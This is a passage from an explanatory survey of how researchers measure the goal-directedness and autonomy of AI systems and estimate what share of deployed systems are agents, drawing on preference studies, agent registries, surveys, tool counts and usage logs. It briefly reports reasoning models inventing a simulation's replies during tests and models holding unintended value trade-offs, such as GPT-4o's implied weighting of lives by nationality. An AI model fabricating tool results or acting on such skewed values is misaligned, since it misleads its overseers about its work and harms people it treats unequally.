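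The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly general about a model. A separate test, in which a tower kept falling down and the model could rebuild it or give up, gave a similar order except for the Gemini models. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they were still well below what its measuring ability allowed.

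A low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model has weak goals. For example, its developers may have trained it to give short answers, which would compete with careful measuring. The score also covers only the goal in the prompt, so a perfectly obedient tool could get a 1 and a system with a strong goal of its own could get a 0. The test is therefore more useful for predicting how well a tool-using agent will carry out an assigned task than for finding systems that have their own goals.

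These scores are now mostly of historical interest. Everitt and colleagues also tried reasoning models but excluded them because the models often made up the simulation's replies. Arghal and colleagues took a similar precaution in their later grid experiments with GPT-OSS-20B. They tested the model's basic abilities before looking for goals, since a model that always fails may simply be unable to do the task.

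### Consistent choices

Researchers can also ask models what they prefer. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%, and required them to choose one from each pair. They presented each pair in both orders, because a model with no preference may always pick the option labelled "A".

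They then looked for a utility function that would explain the choices. Each outcome x gets an average utility μₓ and a variance σₓ², which allows for some inconsistency. The probability that the model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has an average utility of 1, y has 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time.

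The fitted utilities predicted the choices of more capable models better than those of less capable ones. More capable models also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples, but the largest models had them in less than 1%. Some models had preferences that no developer is likely to have wanted. GPT-4o's utilities, for instance, implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

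Mazeika and colleagues concluded that these models have value systems in a meaningful sense. They found that the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed much the same when they translated the questions, added typing errors, changed the labels or put long software logs before the questions.

As Shah pointed out, though, a system can be coherent without being goal-directed. The most relevant result probably comes from open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, but they only answered questions and did not have to act on their answers.

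### Finer differences and other contexts

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) used outcomes from the same list to test newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. If a model prefers an outcome to a kayak, it should also prefer a better version of that outcome to the kayak. For each of 100 outcomes, they wrote three worse versions and three better ones, then had the model choose between each of the seven and 30 other statements, 20 times per pair. A set of seven passed if the model chose each version at least as often as any worse one.

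| Model | Passed, reasoning off | Passed, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

The average across 16 model configurations was 59.5%. Coherence did not clearly improve with scale, since GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4. Reasoning helped every GPT-5.4 model but not GLM-4.5. When the models compared two versions directly, they picked the better one about 97% of the time.

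A single small dip among the seven versions counts as a failure, but a model that ignores the improvements altogether passes. This leniency may have helped Claude Opus 4.6, whose average choices changed little from the worst version to the best. With reasoning on, its choices showed a statistically significant trend in only 58% of cases, compared with an average of 77%. A high pass rate can therefore mean either that a model's values are coherent or that it pays little attention to the differences between versions.

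Ajayi and colleagues' results are compatible with the rarity of cycles in the earlier study. Two outcomes drawn from a list of 500 are usually very different, so most comparisons are probably easy. Neighbouring versions of one outcome are much more alike, and a model can have a reliable general ranking without a precise one.

Preferences also depend on what a model is doing when it chooses. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between 50 outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no such task. The overall rankings were very similar across contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96, but on average 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death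 in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other contexts.

The rates at which models traded one outcome for another also varied with context. For the median pair, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest, and the typical difference between two contexts was a factor of 1.55. In a related experiment where Llama-3.3-70B ranked countries, context made a significant difference in 37% of comparisons, while paraphrasing did so in 10%.

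A model that writes a Reddit post may be predicting what a Reddit user would say. Trhlik and colleagues did not try to distinguish this from a change in the model's own preferences.

Other studies also found that a test's wording or design affects the values it appears to reveal. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) reports that asking a moral question in several phrasings exposed inconsistencies that a single phrasing would miss. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found significant limitations in surveys of models' cultural values. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) describes a stable core of values in advanced models but also finds that answers vary when researchers repeat a question, so it treats a model's values as a distribution rather than a fixed point.

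### Preferences as incentives

A model could give perfectly stable answers about its preferences and still not act on them. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) describes a more direct test. The experimenters first showed that explicit encouragement could change the quality of models' work on realistic tasks. They then offered the models outcomes the models had ranked highly as rewards for good work. The paper concludes that coherent preferences in choice tests are not evidence that those preferences motivate a model or affect its behaviour elsewhere.

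This test is closer to Grace's question than a list of choices, because an agent with its own agenda should work harder at things that advance it. The result is not conclusive, because a person might also ignore a large reward offered by a stranger who had no obvious way to pay it. A stronger test would let the model's work actually bring about the outcome, at least inside a simulation that the model had reason to take seriously.

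### The same model before and after training

Testing one model before and after a stage of training tells us more about what makes a model coherent or goal-directed than comparing different models does. Those models also differ in size, data and design, so comparing them can't isolate the cause.

Ajayi and colleagues tested both the base and finished versions of GLM-4.5. The base version, trained only to predict text, passed their test 10.1% of the time, while the finished version passed 79.5% of the time with reasoning off. This fits the idea that training after the text-prediction stage makes choices more coherent, but it does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the comparison covers everything the developers did after that stage.

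Ajayi and colleagues also tested the two versions differently. They had the finished model make 20 choices per pair, but scored the base model from the probabilities it assigned to the answers. If those scores were more finely graded than a count of 20 choices, they would have shown tiny dips that the count missed, and each dip would have counted as a failure. On a less strict measure of how closely the choices follow a rising curve, the base model scored 0.964 and the finished one 0.957. Training may therefore have made the preferences more decisive without making their general direction more consistent.

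Mazeika and colleagues also tested a model before and after training, but they trained it to imitate example answers instead of using reinforcement learning. They simulated an assembly of American citizens, collected its choices, and trained Llama-3.1-8B to give the same answers. The model's agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, but the rate at which it named its highest-utility option in open-ended questions fell slightly, from 36.6% to 30.0%. So a modest amount of training can change which outcomes a model says it prefers without making it act on its preferences more consistently.

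To test the claim that reinforcement learning selects for goals, researchers would need to compare copies of a model saved just before and just after that stage of training, using the same prompts, tools and scoring for both. They would also need tasks unlike those in training, because a model that had only learned to finish coding jobs would look more goal-directed on any test that resembled a coding job. Everitt and colleagues' method would suit this comparison well because their score adjusts for ability, which reinforcement learning also improves.

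### Profiles and rating scales

Two proposals from 2026 aim to describe a system's agency more broadly. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, use a theory from neuroscience in which an agent has beliefs about the world and preferences about what it will observe. The agent chooses actions that should bring about preferred observations or reduce its uncertainty. They measure agency by empowerment, which is how much information an agent's choice of action can carry about what it will observe next. If every action leads to a different, certain result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of actions.

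In one calculation of empowerment, a simulated agent in a maze can go left or right, where it will find either cheese or an electric shock, or go to a cue that shows which side has the cheese. At the start, left and right look equally likely to lead to cheese, so they count as one action. Going to the cue is the other, so the agent has two distinguishable options and its empowerment is 1 bit. After it visits the cue, all three actions have different predictable results, and empowerment rises to log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. Once the agent goes left or right, it cannot leave, so its empowerment is 0.

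Wilson and colleagues demonstrated the measure only on this small agent, not on a language model. The scores come from a calculation, so there were no ratings to compare. The measure may also be a poor guide to which systems are agents. The same agent has low, medium or high agency depending on where it is, and its score drops to zero when it gets the cheese. The score also depends on how researchers describe the maze. In a standard software version with 24 possible observations, empowerment is already at its maximum before the agent visits the cue. Applying the measure to a coding agent would require listing its possible actions and their results, which is much harder than listing three moves in a maze.

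*The Autonomous Agency Scale* (Presgraves, 2026) rates real products from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions, including memory over time, use of the environment, social behaviour and goal formation. Each product gets one set of ratings while in use and another while idle. An idle system that runs on a schedule gets a 2, and one that responds to events gets a 3. To get a 4, a system must keep producing actions from its internal state without prompts, schedules or outside events.

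| System | Average in use | Average when idle |
|---|---|---|
| Airi | 3.71 | 3.86 |
| Hermes Agent | 2.43 | 1.86 |
| Manus | 2.43 | 0.71 |
| Claude Code | 2.29 | 0.57 |
| Siri | 1.71 | 0.29 |
| ChatGPT | 1.57 | 0.86 |

The separate idle ratings are useful because they help show whether a system has goals beyond the task someone gave it. Claude Code, for example, gets a 3 for goal formation during a task and a 0 when idle.

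These ratings are weak evidence. Presgraves did them all alone, so nobody knows whether other raters would agree. Presgraves also developed Airi, the companion program that scored highest, and rated it after about eleven months of use. The other five ratings rely mainly on public documentation and product behaviour as of May 2026.

Airi's idle ratings also depend on a debatable distinction. A timer wakes the program regularly, and Presgraves treats this as a supply of computing time rather than a schedule, because the program's internal state determines what it does next. A rater who disagreed would lower the affected ratings from 4 to 2. If all six of Airi's idle ratings of 4 were affected, its idle average would fall from 3.86 to 2.14.

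### From tested models to deployed systems

Presgraves chose the six systems to compare different kinds of product, so the share of them that are agents is not an estimate for AI systems in general. That share depends on which products are included and which rating is used. Four of the six get at least a 3 for goal formation in use, which would make the share 67%. Only Airi gets a 4 for goal formation when idle, which would make it 17%, or 0% for a rater who treats Airi's timer as a schedule.

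The other experiments have the same limitation, because researchers choose models that are well known, easy to access or useful for a comparison, rather than sampling them in proportion to their use. These tests can support claims such as "Claude 3.7 Sonnet used its abilities more fully than GPT-4o on these block-stacking tasks", but they can't show what fraction of deployed systems would behave like either model.

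Testing every popular model would not be enough either, since people run the same model in different scaffolds. If a model scores 0.8 for goal-directedness as a coding agent and 0.3 in a chat window, and 70% of its work is chat and the rest is coding, its work-weighted average is 0.45. A laboratory that tested it only as a coding agent would report 0.8, even if its measurements were perfect.

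## Registries, surveys and published tools

Laboratory tests show how particular models behave, but estimating the agent share also requires a count of the systems people use. Nobody has a full count, so researchers have relied on what outsiders can see: products on the market, open-source code, questionnaires, and the tools that developers publish for AI systems to call. Nearly all of these counts cover tool-using agents and provide almost no evidence about whether any of those agents have goals of their own.

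### The AI Agent Index

Researchers at MIT, Cambridge, Harvard and several other universities run the AI Agent Index, a public database of agents. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) listed 67 systems as of the end of 2024. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) listed 30 a year later. This drop of more than half does not show that the number of agents fell.

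The list got shorter because Staufer and colleagues decided to describe fewer systems in more depth, and wrote stricter entry rules to match. The field itself was growing quickly. They counted more than twice as many papers mentioning "AI agent" or "agentic AI" in 2025 as in the previous five years combined.

For the 2024 list, Casper and colleagues applied Chan and colleagues' four characteristics of agency fairly loosely. A system had to have meaningfully more agency than ChatGPT running GPT-4o, which could hold an open-ended conversation and search the web. It also had to be open source or in real use as a product, work competitively off the shelf, and handle diverse tasks. These criteria excluded bare models, most kits for building agents, unnamed systems from benchmark papers, and programs that only proposed fixes for software problems. Different versions of a system shared one entry.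 The researchers made some exceptions for systems that leading companies had announced but not yet released, such as OpenAI's o3.

The rules for the 2025 list have three parts:

- Agency: a system must meet four conditions. It does most of the work independently, though it may need a person for critical decisions. It can pursue a high-level objective and reliably make at least three tool calls on its own. It can change things on a computer and choose which tools to use. It can also handle vague instructions across a range of related tasks.
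- Impact: at least one of three conditions must hold. The system has attracted at least 10,000 web searches or 20,000 stars on GitHub (a site where developers share code), its developer is worth at least $1 billion, or its developer belongs to one of several groups of prominent AI companies.
- Practicality: the system must be publicly available, usable without software engineering skills, and suitable for general-purpose work.

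Many of the 67 earlier entries would probably fail these rules even though they are as agentic as before. Eighteen came from academic laboratories, which are rarely worth $1 billion. Others were specialised coding systems, which the general-purpose rule excludes. For example, Staufer and colleagues excluded GitHub Copilot as too narrow but kept Claude Code because people can use it for general work by having it write and run code.

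The entries also vary widely in what they represent. Thirteen of the 30 are business platforms, such as Microsoft Copilot Studio, on which customers build their own agents. Staufer and colleagues gave each platform one entry, describing the most capable agent a customer could readily set up on it. One entry could therefore stand for thousands of agents, or for very few if customers mostly built simple ones.

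Neither list gives an agent share, because neither includes the AI systems that are not agents. Staufer and colleagues found 95 candidates for 2025 by searching for agents, and 30 of them (32%) qualified. That percentage is not an agent share either, because the other 65 are not a sample of ordinary AI systems, and some are probably agents that were too obscure or too specialised to qualify. Another website lists more than 600 products as agentic. Dividing 30 by 600 gives 5%, but that is roughly the share of advertised agents that met Staufer and colleagues' rules, including those about fame and money.

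A better approach would be to start from a list made for another purpose, such as an app store's catalog of AI products, and apply only the four agency conditions to a random sample. This would estimate what share of the store's AI products are agents, but not what share of use they account for.

The index's autonomy ratings may be more useful than the number of agents it lists. Staufer and colleagues used a five-level scale based on the user's role, from operator (level 1) through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer (level 5). According to the AI Agent Index website, browser agents operate at levels 4 to 5. Business agents are at levels 1 to 2 during design and levels 3 to 5 once they are running, so a single rating per product would hide a large difference.

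### Reading the code

Researchers can inspect the scaffold of an open-source system directly. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) rated systems from the scaffold's code, also called orchestration code. This method is inexpensive and carries no risk of an agent doing damage during the test, because it doesn't require running the agents.

They tried it on applications that use AutoGen, an open-source framework for building systems of one or more agents that can talk to each other and use tools. Each application got a rating of low, middle or high autonomy on five attributes. Two of these, actions and environment, concern the system's possible impact, and the other three concern oversight.

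| Attribute | Low autonomy | Middle | High autonomy | Applications (low, middle, high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Preset tools | Can run any code | 0, 2, 8 |
| Environment | Limited internet, memory and computing | Sealed off from the host machine | Internet and host machine | 1, 2, 7 |
| Orchestration | Fixed sequence | Flexible, with a limit | No limit | 2, 5, 3 |
| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Consults the user about stopping | Never consults the user | 2, 1, 7 |
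| Observability | Dashboard or explanations for users | Logs | No logs | 5, 5, 0 |

Many of the ratings depend on a single setting. AutoGen's human input parameter, for instance, has three possible values. "Always" makes an agent ask for input after every step, "terminate" lets it continue until the user tells it to stop, and "never" lets it run without waiting for input. A rater who finds "never" throughout the code gives the application a high rating for the relevant attribute.

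Three researchers rated ten applications and agreed on a final set of ratings. Applying different rules to these ratings gives very different agent shares:

- Eight of the ten applications can run any code, so the share is 80% if that is the only requirement.
- Five of those eight also have an unrestricted environment and never consult the user, which gives 50%.
- Only two of those five, Letta and Langflow, also have no limit on how long their agents can interact, which gives 20%.
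- Both of them keep logs or show users what is happening, so a rule that required high autonomy on all five attributes would give 0%.

Cihon and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa to measure how well the raters agreed before they settled on the final ratings. On this scale, 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The overall value was 0.64, but it ranged from 0.67 for orchestration to 0.30 for actions. The low agreement on actions is a problem for anyone counting tool-using agents, since what a system can do is central to most definitions. A developer can write custom tools or add a second framework, and a rater who looks mainly at the AutoGen settings might miss them.

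Human oversight was also hard to reduce to one rating. Dream Team and GraphRAG each have one agent that consults the user and others that don't. Dream Team got the high rating and GraphRAG the low one, perhaps because Dream Team uses the user mainly as a fallback, while GraphRAG relies on the user as its main source of input. Cihon and colleagues also ask whether an agent that needs approval after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that needs approval after every mouse click, and the answer probably depends on what the clicks do.

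Unlike a registry, code inspection can start from a known total. More than 2,300 GitHub projects depended on AutoGen at the time of the trial, so researchers could rate a random sample and estimate the share that met a given rule. The trial's researchers instead chose ten projects, five for their popularity and five for their significance. Since people use AutoGen to build agents, even a perfect sample would provide little information about AI systems in general. Sampling from all public projects that call a language model would be more informative. Cihon and colleagues suggest having AI systems help with the grading, which might make a study of that size affordable.

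Such a sample would still exclude most commercial products, whose code is private. It would also overrepresent abandoned experiments unless somebody weighted the projects by use. The method deliberately leaves out how specific an agent's goals are, because that depends partly on the model and on what happens when the system runs.

### What practitioners call an agent

Surveys can cover private systems, because their builders can describe them without publishing code. The most detailed is *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 306 valid survey responses from practitioners and interviews with the teams behind 20 systems. It focuses on the 86 survey responses about systems in full or limited use.

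The best-known result, from a survey by Pan and colleagues, is that 68% of deployed agents run at most ten steps before a person has to step in. Only 60 respondents answered that question, so the figure represents about 41 systems. A random sample of 60 would have a 95% margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way, but Pan and colleagues did not sample randomly. They recruited respondents through agent conferences, an online course and their professional networks.

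The survey let respondents decide what counted as an agent. They first reported how many systems they worked on that they would "personally describe" as AI agents, agentic or assistants. Those who answered none then reported whether colleagues or other stakeholders called the systems agentic. Near the end, respondents could also say whether the system was really an assistant and not an agent. The sample therefore consists almost entirely of systems that somebody called an agent or an assistant, and the share of agents in it is close to 100% by construction.

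The survey is better evidence about how agentic those systems are. If a system had to be able to take more than ten steps without a user's input to count as an agent, only 32% of the 60 would qualify. If five steps were enough, 53% would. However, these figures measure how many steps a system can take, and some tasks may only require a few, so a system that reliably finishes a job in three steps might need less supervision than one that takes thirty poorly chosen ones.

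Pan and colleagues found similar limits in their interviews, where 16 of the 20 systems followed a workflow that people had laid out in advance. One of these automates part of the insurance approval process. It always checks coverage, then medical necessity, then risks, and the model has some freedom only within each stage. Only one of the 20 systems could explore without such constraints, and only inside an isolated test environment. Most of these agents would therefore fail a definition that requires a system to make its own overall plan, although all 20 were in production or a pilot.

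These limits seem to be partly a choice, since teams told the interviewers that they gave up some autonomy for reliability. The systems in the full survey, which also covers prototypes and research projects, could typically run for more steps than the deployed ones. Someone who judged agents by research demonstrations would therefore probably overestimate the autonomy of deployed ones. But the survey ran from July to October 2025, and Pan and colleagues warn against treating its results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

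Weighting systems by use could change the results considerably. Of the 35 respondents who reported how many people used their system, about 15 had hundreds of daily users and about nine had from 10,000 to more than a million. Together, those nine systems must have at least six times as many users as the 15. If the nine ran for hundreds of steps and the 15 for only a few, most systems would be tightly limited, but most users would have a highly autonomous one. The published results don't show how the number of steps varies with the number of users.

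### Company surveys

The consultancy McKinsey runs a much larger survey, which had 1,719 respondents in 97 countries in May and June 2026. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents from organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion said their organisations were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The figure for smaller organisations stayed at 22%.

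These are percentages of respondents, although people often quote them as percentages of companies. McKinsey weighted the answers by each country's contribution to the world economy, and 36% of the respondents worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion, which are a tiny minority of all businesses.

The result also depends on what "scaling" means. In Diario TI's *Impacto financiero de la IA*, a Spanish-language report on the survey, the 40% covers organisations scaling agents in one or more functions, such as IT or software engineering. ITPro's *A striking finding this year is the gap between individual gains* gives a lower figure, with about two in ten of all respondents saying that they had reached the scaling phase with agents across their organisation. Staufer and colleagues note a much higher figure for a looser criterion, with 62% of respondents to the 2025 survey saying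 that their organisations were at least experimenting with agents.

McKinsey's results list chatbots, AI agents and software coding agents separately. This avoids treating all AI as agents, but it also separates coding agents from AI agents, although they are one of the clearest examples of tool-using agents. Adding the two results would count many organisations twice, while using only the AI agent result might miss organisations that use only coding agents. For comparison, ITPro reports that 47% of organisations were scaling chatbots.

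None of these figures measures how much of an organisation's AI work agents do. Suppose 100 large companies each use the same amount of AI, and the number with agents rises from 27 to 40. If agents do 10% of the AI work at each company that has them, their share of all the AI work rises from 2.7% to 4%. If they do half, it rises from 13.5% to 20%. The survey results would be the same in both cases. The share could fall while more companies adopted agents, if employees' use of chatbots grew faster.

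Other business statistics often count agents together with the rest of AI. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares McKinsey's survey with figures from the US Census Bureau and the payments company Ramp, and concludes that there is no single rate of AI adoption. Ramp counted 55.9% of the American businesses in its data as AI adopters in September 2026 because they had paid for an AI product or service that month, whether they bought one chatbot subscription or ran agents all day.

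An official figure for AI adoption has the same limitation unless the questionnaire asks about agents separately, because an adoption rate for AI in general cannot be split into agents and tools afterwards. Forecasters should check the questionnaire's wording before they use a figure, even when the survey is large and well designed. Surveys of individual users have a similar problem. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study of published tools, notes that these surveys often fail to distinguish using a language model from using an agent.

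### Published tools

Stein counted the tools themselves. Many developers connect AI systems to other software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard released in November 2024. A developer writes a small program called an MCP server, which offers one or more tools that an AI system can call. A calendar server might offer one tool that lists appointments and another that adds them.

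Stein searched GitHub and Smithery, a directory of such servers, and began with 73,338 possible entries. After removing duplicates, servers that no GitHub user had starred, and entries that were not working servers with clearly described tools, there were 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then sorted the tools into three types:

- Perception tools read or retrieve information, such as a tool that searches for concert tickets.
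- Reasoning tools help to analyse something, such as a calculator or a tool for working through biomedical questions.
- Action tools change something outside the model, such as a tool that edits a file, sends an email or transfers cryptocurrency.

To check the sorting, 14 people each labelled 100 tools, and they agreed with the model 81% of the time.

Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of use. Much of the growth came from tools that let an AI system control a web browser or a whole computer. Over the whole period, action tools made up 65% of use but only 36% of published tools, while perception tools made up 32% of use and 51% of published tools.

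"Use" here is an estimate from downloads. Stein found download records for only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers, and those servers offered 24% of the tools. Someone can download and install a server without an AI system ever calling it. The records also miss servers that run remotely and copies that companies keep on their own systems. Stein warns that the downloads may mostly reflect what developers are trying out rather than what organisations use routinely.

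Downloads also cover whole servers, so Stein counted each download as one use of every tool on the server. This gives extra weight to servers with many tools. Suppose a browser-control server with 20 action tools is downloaded 100 times, and a search server with one perception tool is downloaded 1,000 times. Action tools would account for 2,000 of the 3,000 estimated uses, or 67%, even though the browser server had only 9% of the downloads. If popular browser and computer tools tend to come on servers with many tools, this weighting could explain part of the measured rise.

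The overall direction is probably right. Action tools rose from 21% to 71% among servers from registered companies, which account for more than half of all downloads. That makes it less likely that hobbyists were responsible for the whole trend.

Even a perfect count would measure the share of tools, not the share of AI systems. An assistant with nine tools for reading files and one for editing them can act on its environment, but only 10% of its tools are action tools. If its developer combined the nine reading tools into one, that share would rise to 50% without changing what the assistant can do. Chatbots without tools do not appear in the data. The rise from 27% to 65% therefore does not mean that 65% of AI systems are now agents, or that agents do 65% of AI work.

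It is better evidence that systems that use tools can do more with them. This would raise the directness of a system's impact, which is on Chan and colleagues' list, but might not change its autonomy. As Stein points out, autonomy depends on how someone configures a system, not on which tools it has. For example, one product might require a person to approve every message an email tool sends, while another might let the same tool send hundreds without approval.

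The number of published tools is also a poor guide to growth. It rose from about 4,900 in January 2025 to 177,000 in February 2026, partly because tools have become easier to make. Over the same period, the share of new servers with signs of AI help in their first month rose from 6% to 62%. If a coding agent can write a server in an afternoon, developers may publish many that hardly anyone uses.

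### Tools matched to occupations

The AI company Cohere later built a bigger collection to find out what work these tools could do. *Automation's Early Footprint* (2026) covers 696,291 tools on 123,069 servers, which researchers gathered from seven public directories in May 2026. The collection is bigger than Stein's because of different rules as well as three months of growth. For example, Stein required at least one star from a GitHub user and took most servers from GitHub.

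Cohere's researchers matched each tool to the closest task in O\*NET, a US government database that breaks occupations down into tasks, and asked a language model whether the tool could carry out that task. Tools did not count if they only gave a worker information or handled one step of a process while a person coordinated the rest. About 18,000 tools, or 2.6%, passed.

Stein also used O\*NET, but to identify the kind of work each tool supports. A tool that edits a file could therefore count as an action tool for software development in Stein's data but fail Cohere's test, because editing one file is not a whole task. Software dominates in both studies. Stein classified 67% of tools and 90% of server downloads as software and IT, and most of the tools that Cohere could match to an occupation were in computing.

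Cohere calls 2.6% a floor because companies keep many of their tools private. Including those tools would increase the number that pass, but it would also increase the total, so the percentage would rise only if private tools passed more often than public ones. Cohere thinks this is plausible because private tools probably handle more of the office processes that occupational databases describe.

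The 2.6% is also weak evidence of how much work agents can do, because an agent can combine tools. A coding agent can fix a failing test by calling several tools, each of which does only part of the job. Cohere found that most of the categories of unmatched tools covered pieces of familiar work that were smaller than an O\*NET task.

Across 65 occupations in Cohere's data, experts' judgments of what AI could do predicted where developers had built tools, but workers' wishes about what to automate did not. This suggests that developers have so far built what was feasible. It is weak evidence against the argument that demand will produce agents, because the workers who do a job usually don't decide whether to buy software for it.

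Out of 923 occupations, 419 had no matching tools. Some of these jobs are mostly physical, so software tools would be of little use. Agents may still be used in the others, because a system that can control a browser can use many of the websites and programs that a person in that job would use. Stein found that such general-purpose tools had grown from 41% to 50% of downloads. If this continues, researchers will learn less and less from published tools about which jobs agents do, and will need records of how agents used those tools.

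## Usage records of deployed systems

Companies that run AI systems can log how people use them, and some have begun to publish summaries of how many people used a product and how much text it produced. Most of these companies sell the agents they describe.

### Codex and ChatGPT

OpenAI's *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to publishing an agent share. It compares people's use of ChatGPT with their use of Codex, an agent that can inspect files, run commands, and write or edit code and documents. It looks separately at people with personal accounts, people with accounts through an organisation, and OpenAI's own staff. The figures cover the 28 days to June 11, 2026. An active user is anyone who used either product in that time, and output tokens are the tokens the products generated.

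| Group | Active users who used Codex | Output tokens from Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Under 1% | 16.5% |
| Organisations | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI staff | Nearly all | 99.8% |

For the same individuals in the same month, the agent share is under 1% if one counts users and 16.5% if one counts output.

The gap implies that people who use Codex get far more output from it than people usually get from ChatGPT. The following calculation is arithmetic from the published shares, not a result of the study, and it assumes that nearly all active users also use ChatGPT. If u is the share of active users who use Codex and t is Codex's share of output tokens, then

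(Codex output per Codex user) / (ChatGPT output per ChatGPT user) = (t / u) / (1 − t)

For organisations, the ratio is (0.633 / 0.173) / 0.367, or about 10. For individuals, u is below 0.01, so the ratio is at least (0.165 / 0.01) / 0.835, or about 20. The assumption doesn't matter much, because the ratio for organisations would still be about 8 if none of their Codex users had used ChatGPT.

This doesn't mean that Codex makes a given person produce 10 or 20 times as much. People who take up Codex may already have been heavy ChatGPT users, and a few very heavy users could account for most of the Codex output.

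Johnston and colleagues' figures for particular jobs suggest that use is very uneven. The average engineer with an organisational account got 26.8% of their output tokens from Codex, but Codex produced 88.3% of these engineers' combined output. For legal staff, the figures were 1.9% and 17.6%. The lower figures weight everyone equally, while the higher ones weight people by their output. Suppose three engineers each produce one unit of output with ChatGPT, and a fourth produces 20 units with Codex. The average engineer's Codex share is 25%, but Codex's share of the total is 20/23, or 87%. The first figure is better for judging how many engineers have changed the way they work, and the second for judging what produces the output.

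These shares can also change quickly. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that barely more than 0% of active organisational users used Codex in August 2025. Inside OpenAI, legal and recruiting staff barely used Codex in January 2026. By early April it produced about 20% of their output tokens, and within another month about 75%.

OpenAI was encouraging its staff to use Codex at the time, with training sessions and regular feedback, and it doesn't limit how much they use it. Johnston and colleagues treat the company as a preview of what may happen elsewhere once there are few obstacles. They may be right, but people who build and sell a product have reasons to use it besides its usefulness, so the 99.8% figure is better treated as a scenario than a forecast. All six researchers also worked for OpenAI, two of them as paid contractors.

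The denominator includes only ChatGPT and Codex. An engineer who writes code with Codex and uses a competitor's chatbot for everything else will appear in the data to get all of their output from an agent. If an engineer chats with ChatGPT but writes code with Claude Code, they will appear not to use agents at all.

Even for OpenAI's own products, the overall share depends on how much output each group generates. Excluding staff, Codex's overall share would be about 31% if individuals generated 70% of the output and organisations 30%, and about 49% if those proportions were reversed.

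### Tool calls as a sign of agency

These figures treat all use of Codex as agentic and all use of ChatGPT as conversational. Johnston and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification, because ChatGPT can browse the web and run code, and some people just talk to Codex. Tool use only partly matches the division, since 60.3% of Codex turns and 21.9% of ChatGPT turns called at least one tool in the week before June 11. (A turn is a user's request and whatever the system does in response before it stops.)

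One could count every turn that calls a tool as agentic, regardless of product. Most agentic turns would then be in ChatGPT if it handles more than 2.75 times as many turns as Codex, which seems likely because many more people use it. With 20 ChatGPT turns for each Codex turn, for example, ChatGPT would account for 88% of agentic turns.

Tool calls are also an unreliable sign of agency. If someone asks ChatGPT for tomorrow's weather and it runs one web search, it has called a tool, but the person has delegated very little. Counting tool calls can miss agentic work too. Codex might read files in one turn, work out how to reorganise them in the next, and make the changes in a third. The second turn calls no tool, although it is part of a long delegated job, so classifying it correctly requires looking at the turns before and after it.

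*The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter rule in its study of Comet, a web browser with a built-in assistant from the AI search company Perplexity. A query counts as agentic only if the assistant takes control of the browser or acts in an outside application, such as an email program. Searching the web and running code in an interpreter don't count, because they exchange information with the outside world without changing anything there.

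This rule works well for the weather question, but it was written for a browser. Taken literally, it could exclude an entire session in which a coding agent edits files and runs tests on a programmer's computer, because this work requires neither a browser nor an outside application. Yang and colleagues also dropped queries that triggered more than one browser-control or application call, so that each remaining query had a clear purpose. They describe the dropped queries as rare, but some may have been among the most agentic in the data.

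Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent much more loosely, as an AI system equipped with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or messaging other agents. Under this definition, ChatGPT is an agent even when nobody asks it to use its tools, and the agent share in OpenAI's data is close to 100%.

### Tokens and work

Output tokens include failed attempts as well as useful work. Between November 2025 and June 2026, monthly token output across both products rose more than fiftyfold for the median researcher at OpenAI and thirteenfold for the median employee in a legal role. The amount of useful work is unlikely to have risen nearly as much. Johnston and colleagues point out that part of the growth comes from the switch to agents itself.

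The number of tokens an agent uses also depends on its scaffold. *GenericAgent* (2026), which introduces a scaffold of that name, reports that the scaffold used fewer tokens, requests and tool calls than the alternatives tested. The scaffold's developers ran that comparison themselves, but large differences of this kind are plausible. If agents produce 60% of all tokens and a leaner scaffold then lets them do the same work with half as many, their share of tokens falls to 43%, even though their share of the work has not changed.

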